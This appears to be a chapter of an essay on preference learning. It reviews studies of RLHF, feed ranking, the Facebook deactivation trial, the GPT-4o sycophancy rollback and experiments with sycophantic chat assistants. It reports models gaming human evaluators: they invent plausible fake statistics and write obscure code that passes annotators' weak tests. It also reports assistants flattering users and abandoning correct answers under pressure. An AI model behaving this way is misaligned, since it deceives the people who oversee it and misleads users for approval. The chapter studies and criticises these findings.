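Annotators may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes this more likely in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because annotators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

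They then hired 35 people to check the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to check the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task | Correct judgements, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
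|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Annotators approved more answers after the training, although the models were hardly more accurate. On the reading task with the specialised reward, the annotators' judgements were less accurate than random guessing. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since the readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

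The annotators' comments help explain the errors. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. In one answer, it made up economic statistics about academic publishing, and an annotator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so people relied on a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

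#### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to earn rewards in without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

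This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the deception. It weakens the evidence about annotators less, because the people in the study did accept most of the trained models' wrong answers to the reading questions, however the models came to write them. They accepted more than two in five wrong answers even from the models before that training. The safest conclusion is that hurried annotators are easy to mislead, and that this study doesn't show how often normal training produces models that mislead them.

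In both tasks, the annotators had false beliefs about the answers that more time or better tests might have corrected. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used the verdicts of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit as the correct answers, so people with more time had settled the questions that the annotators got wrong. For the programming task, they judged correctness with a larger set of tests, about 34 per problem, written by people who were also under no time pressure.

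### Helping annotators find mistakes

Giving annotators more time is expensive, so researchers have also tried helping them with AI. Wen and colleagues list methods in which a model criticises an answer, argues against another model in front of the annotator, writes test cases, or breaks a task into smaller parts. They point out that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where annotators need the most help.

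A fair test has to count the good answers that annotators reject as well as the bad ones they accept. For example, annotators working without help might accept 40 of 50 right answers and 35 of 50 wrong ones, so they judge 40 + 15 = 55 correctly. If an AI critic then finds fault with every answer, they might accept only 15 of the wrong answers but also only 20 of the right ones, so they still judge 20 + 35 = 55 correctly.

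If developers reward the critic whenever annotators agree with its criticisms, it has the same incentive to be convincing as the model it criticises. Rewarding it for finding errors that a hidden test confirms would be safer. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on the true answers instead of on estimates of human approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This method needs an answer key, so it would work better for writing programs than for writing poems.

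When there is no answer key, experts can write guidelines on what annotators should look for. These could correct an oversight, such as failing to check whether a quotation appears in the source, but they can also replace the annotators' judgement with the experts'. Coyne notes that the wording of an instruction affects whose judgement the developer collects. "Which best fits company policy?" asks annotators to apply the company's view, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks them to report what the public thinks.

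Developers often check annotators' work against labels the developers wrote. Coyne considers this a clear sign that they want annotators to extend the developers' own judgement. If the same experts write the guidelines and the labels, annotators who follow the guidelines will score higher even if the experts are wrong. Similarly, students in the two imagined writing courses could learn to agree on whichever doctrine they were taught.

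## Studies of feeds and chat assistants in use

Companies that run social media feeds can manage without annotators, because every share, reply and pause shows them what a user chose. These choices often differ from what users tell researchers they want to see.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether users wanted the posts that such a system picks. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the posts shuffled together and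 said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

Users rated the posts that Twitter had picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest posts, a tiny difference, and they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political posts. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by that measure they preferred Twitter's ranking.

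The posts that Twitter picked were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. The comparison was with the newest posts from accounts users had chosen to follow, so some users' deliberate choice to follow angry accounts can't explain the result.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each user's ten highest-rated posts. Its posts were less angry and partisan than those in Twitter's feed, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's feed.

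The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts by favoring the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more posts from their own side. However, the improvement relied on the researchers' view that hostility is bad, not on anything users had said about their preferences.

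An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. On reflection, people may regret favouring their own race but stand by favouring their own party. If it is bad for people to hear only from their own party, some of their considered preferences need correcting too.

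### A month without Facebook

The Twitter users judged posts one at a time and did not try a different feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of participants to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

People who left Facebook for the four weeks spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported greater well-being, knew less about the news, and had less polarised political views. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less than the people who had stayed, and the reduction lasted. They also asked for less money to leave again.

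The lower price is a problem for economists who use such prices to estimate what Facebook is worth to people. If a woman asks for $100 to leave for four weeks, and afterwards would do it again for $80, the estimate of what four weeks of Facebook is worth to her depends on when she is asked. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual estimates may be too high.

Her lower price could reflect a corrected belief, if she had expected to miss Facebook more than she did. Or the month may only have broken her habit of opening the app, without changing her opinion of it. She may also have talked herself out of wanting what she couldn't have, but by Elster's test this is the least likely explanation, because people kept using Facebook less after they could go back.

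The main reason to call the change an improvement is that people reported greater well-being, much as Lonnie felt better in Railton's example. But participants knew they had left Facebook, and some may have felt better because they expected to. Someone who used Facebook to follow the election might also think that feeling better didn't make up for the loss of news. I therefore think the trial is good evidence that many users had overvalued Facebook by their own standards, but weaker evidence that they were better off overall without it.

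### How approval produced flattery in GPT-4o

Users of a chat assistant can rate its responses directly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents a case of what can go wrong. The company published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and decides how much weight to give each. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

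An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 on the main signal and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 3 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have 20%, the honest answer scores higher, by 4.8 to 4.0. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 5.0 to 4.6. Training then makes flattery more common, although neither answer's score on either signal has changed.

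Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

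OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The company concluded that its testers had noticed a problem that users' approval had hidden. But users also helped correct it, since their feedback was among the things that convinced OpenAI to withdraw the update.

### Flattering assistants in experiments

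Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answers to factual questions. In another, the model was given each side's account of the same quarrel in turn, and the researchers counted how often it told both people they were not in the wrong.

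| Instructions | Affirmed the user | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Correct after pressure | Correct without pressure (other questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 50% | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 78% | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 94% | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Agree even at the cost of accuracy | 94% | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The instructions greatly affected whether the model stood by its answers, though they hardly affected what it could answer. Even without instructions, the model was fairly sycophantic.

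The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. People rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. Adding flattery to the version without instructions did not significantly improve its ratings, perhaps because it already flattered people enough.

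Naveed and Fain warn against concluding that people prefer agreeable falsehoods to the truth. They measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, which often had no correct answer for participants to notice. The accurate version may also have had a colder tone.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ detectably between people with a flattering assistant and the rest. The tasks were easy and an AI model did the grading, so the study could have missed a small difference.

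#### Effects on judgement

Flattery may do more harm when people ask about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. But after discussing a conflict with a sycophantic assistant, participants were more confident they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

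Other results are more reassuring. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about 37% of the time, and the assistant's instructions made no significant difference to how often this happened. People lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the uninstructed one, though the evidence for this difference is borderline. Losing confidence may be an improvement if someone was too sure to begin with.

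*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that took no side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them put more blame on the other person in a conflict. The harm that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on what researchers compare flattery with. An assistant that challenges people might make them more willing to apologise, so a flattering one would look worse compared with it than with a neutral one.

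The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant felt better understood than those with the neutral one, and were more inclined to follow its advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

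They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group), although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood without effort makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. But the comparison may be misleading people, because a friend who asks awkward questions isn't a worse version of an assistant that never does.

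In a last experiment, 500 people talked with all three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. All the participants had tried the alternatives, as Mill's judges must, but only for three exchanges each, and nobody had yet acted on the advice. A better test would let people use each assistant for a few weeks before choosing.

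### What people say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open question about how an AI model should behave. The respondents were English speakers living in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and every other value was requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents.

The respondents did not all mean the same thing by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. They also disagreed about whether AI should act like a human and how strict its safety limits should be. Some gave different instructions for different situations, which an annotator cannot express by choosing between two answers. The respondents' answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as first thoughts rather than considered positions.

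These figures do not show that many people ask for truthfulness and then choose a sycophantic assistant. If the two studies had questioned the same 100 people, and 49 had asked for truthfulness and about 55 had chosen the sycophantic assistant, as few as four could have done both. Even those four might not be inconsistent, since they might want accurate facts about medicine and some sympathy about a quarrel with their sister. To find out how common the inconsistency is, researchers would have to ask people what they want and then watch the same people choose.

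### What developers say they aim for

The two companies whose policies are easiest to compare both reject momentary approval as the goal. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that being helpful does not mean "pleasing the user". Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. If Claude thinks the way a user wants a bug fixed is unwise, it can object, but should then try to fix it the user's way.

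They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they do us good, not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude for a task is usually fine, but less so if the user has said she wants to improve her own abilities. Callard's music student would get help with listening, because she has said what she wants to become. The constitution gives less guidance about a contented listener who has no such wish.

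OpenAI publishes the rules for its assistant in the Model Spec. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version as allowing the assistant to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the assistant should not be "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it has changed the document a good deal since the first version in 2024.

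A written policy is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had also started collecting difficult prompts to test whether its models followed the rules. After withdrawing that version, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat it as a reason to block a release.

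Tests by Naveed and Fain suggest that sycophancy had decreased less than one might hope. When users said they really liked a piece of work, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions gave it warmer feedback in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. With instructions to put accuracy first, the figure was 65%. The tests covered one small model, and ChatGPT may behave differently with OpenAI's own instructions. But they show that a developer willing to accept lower ratings could reduce sycophancy considerably just by asking for accuracy.

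Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that the company has reduced sycophancy in Claude, and Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Less sycophancy would be progress, but it would not show that a model serves people's considered interests. Showing that would require following users for months to find out whether they were glad of the advice and whether it had worked.

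### Which preference is the mistake?

Kazeev and Phan, who propose fixed minimum standards for AI, give more weight to what people say they want than to what they click on. They think people aspire to accuracy and honesty but reward whatever feels right at the time. They cite research which found that false stories spread faster online than true ones because people choose to share them. On this view, people's stated preferences are their considered ones, and they click on other things out of weakness.

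It is reasonable to think the Twitter users made a mistake when they lingered on posts they did not want. But people's stated preferences can also be mistaken. The same users would have removed many of their political opponents' posts, and might have understood politics less well as a result. People may also give the survey answer that sounds most respectable, or forget that they sometimes need comfort more than criticism.

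A man might tell a researcher that he wants blunt criticism of his poems but give a thumbs-up only to praise. He may want criticism but be too vain to reward it, want praise but be embarrassed to admit it, or want criticism on most days but not on the days when he clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that his answer and his clicks are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

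We can sometimes decide what is better for someone by checking something other than their preferences. For example, the misled shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues only had to learn the television's resolution. The complaint emails are different because flattering feedback did their writers no measurable harm.

We could ask good judges whether his poems improve after a year of blunt criticism. But if the poems improve and he no longer enjoys writing them, the judges can assess only the poems. Whether the criticism was worth it depends on how much he should care about writing well, and we can't learn that from his answer to the researcher or from his clicks.
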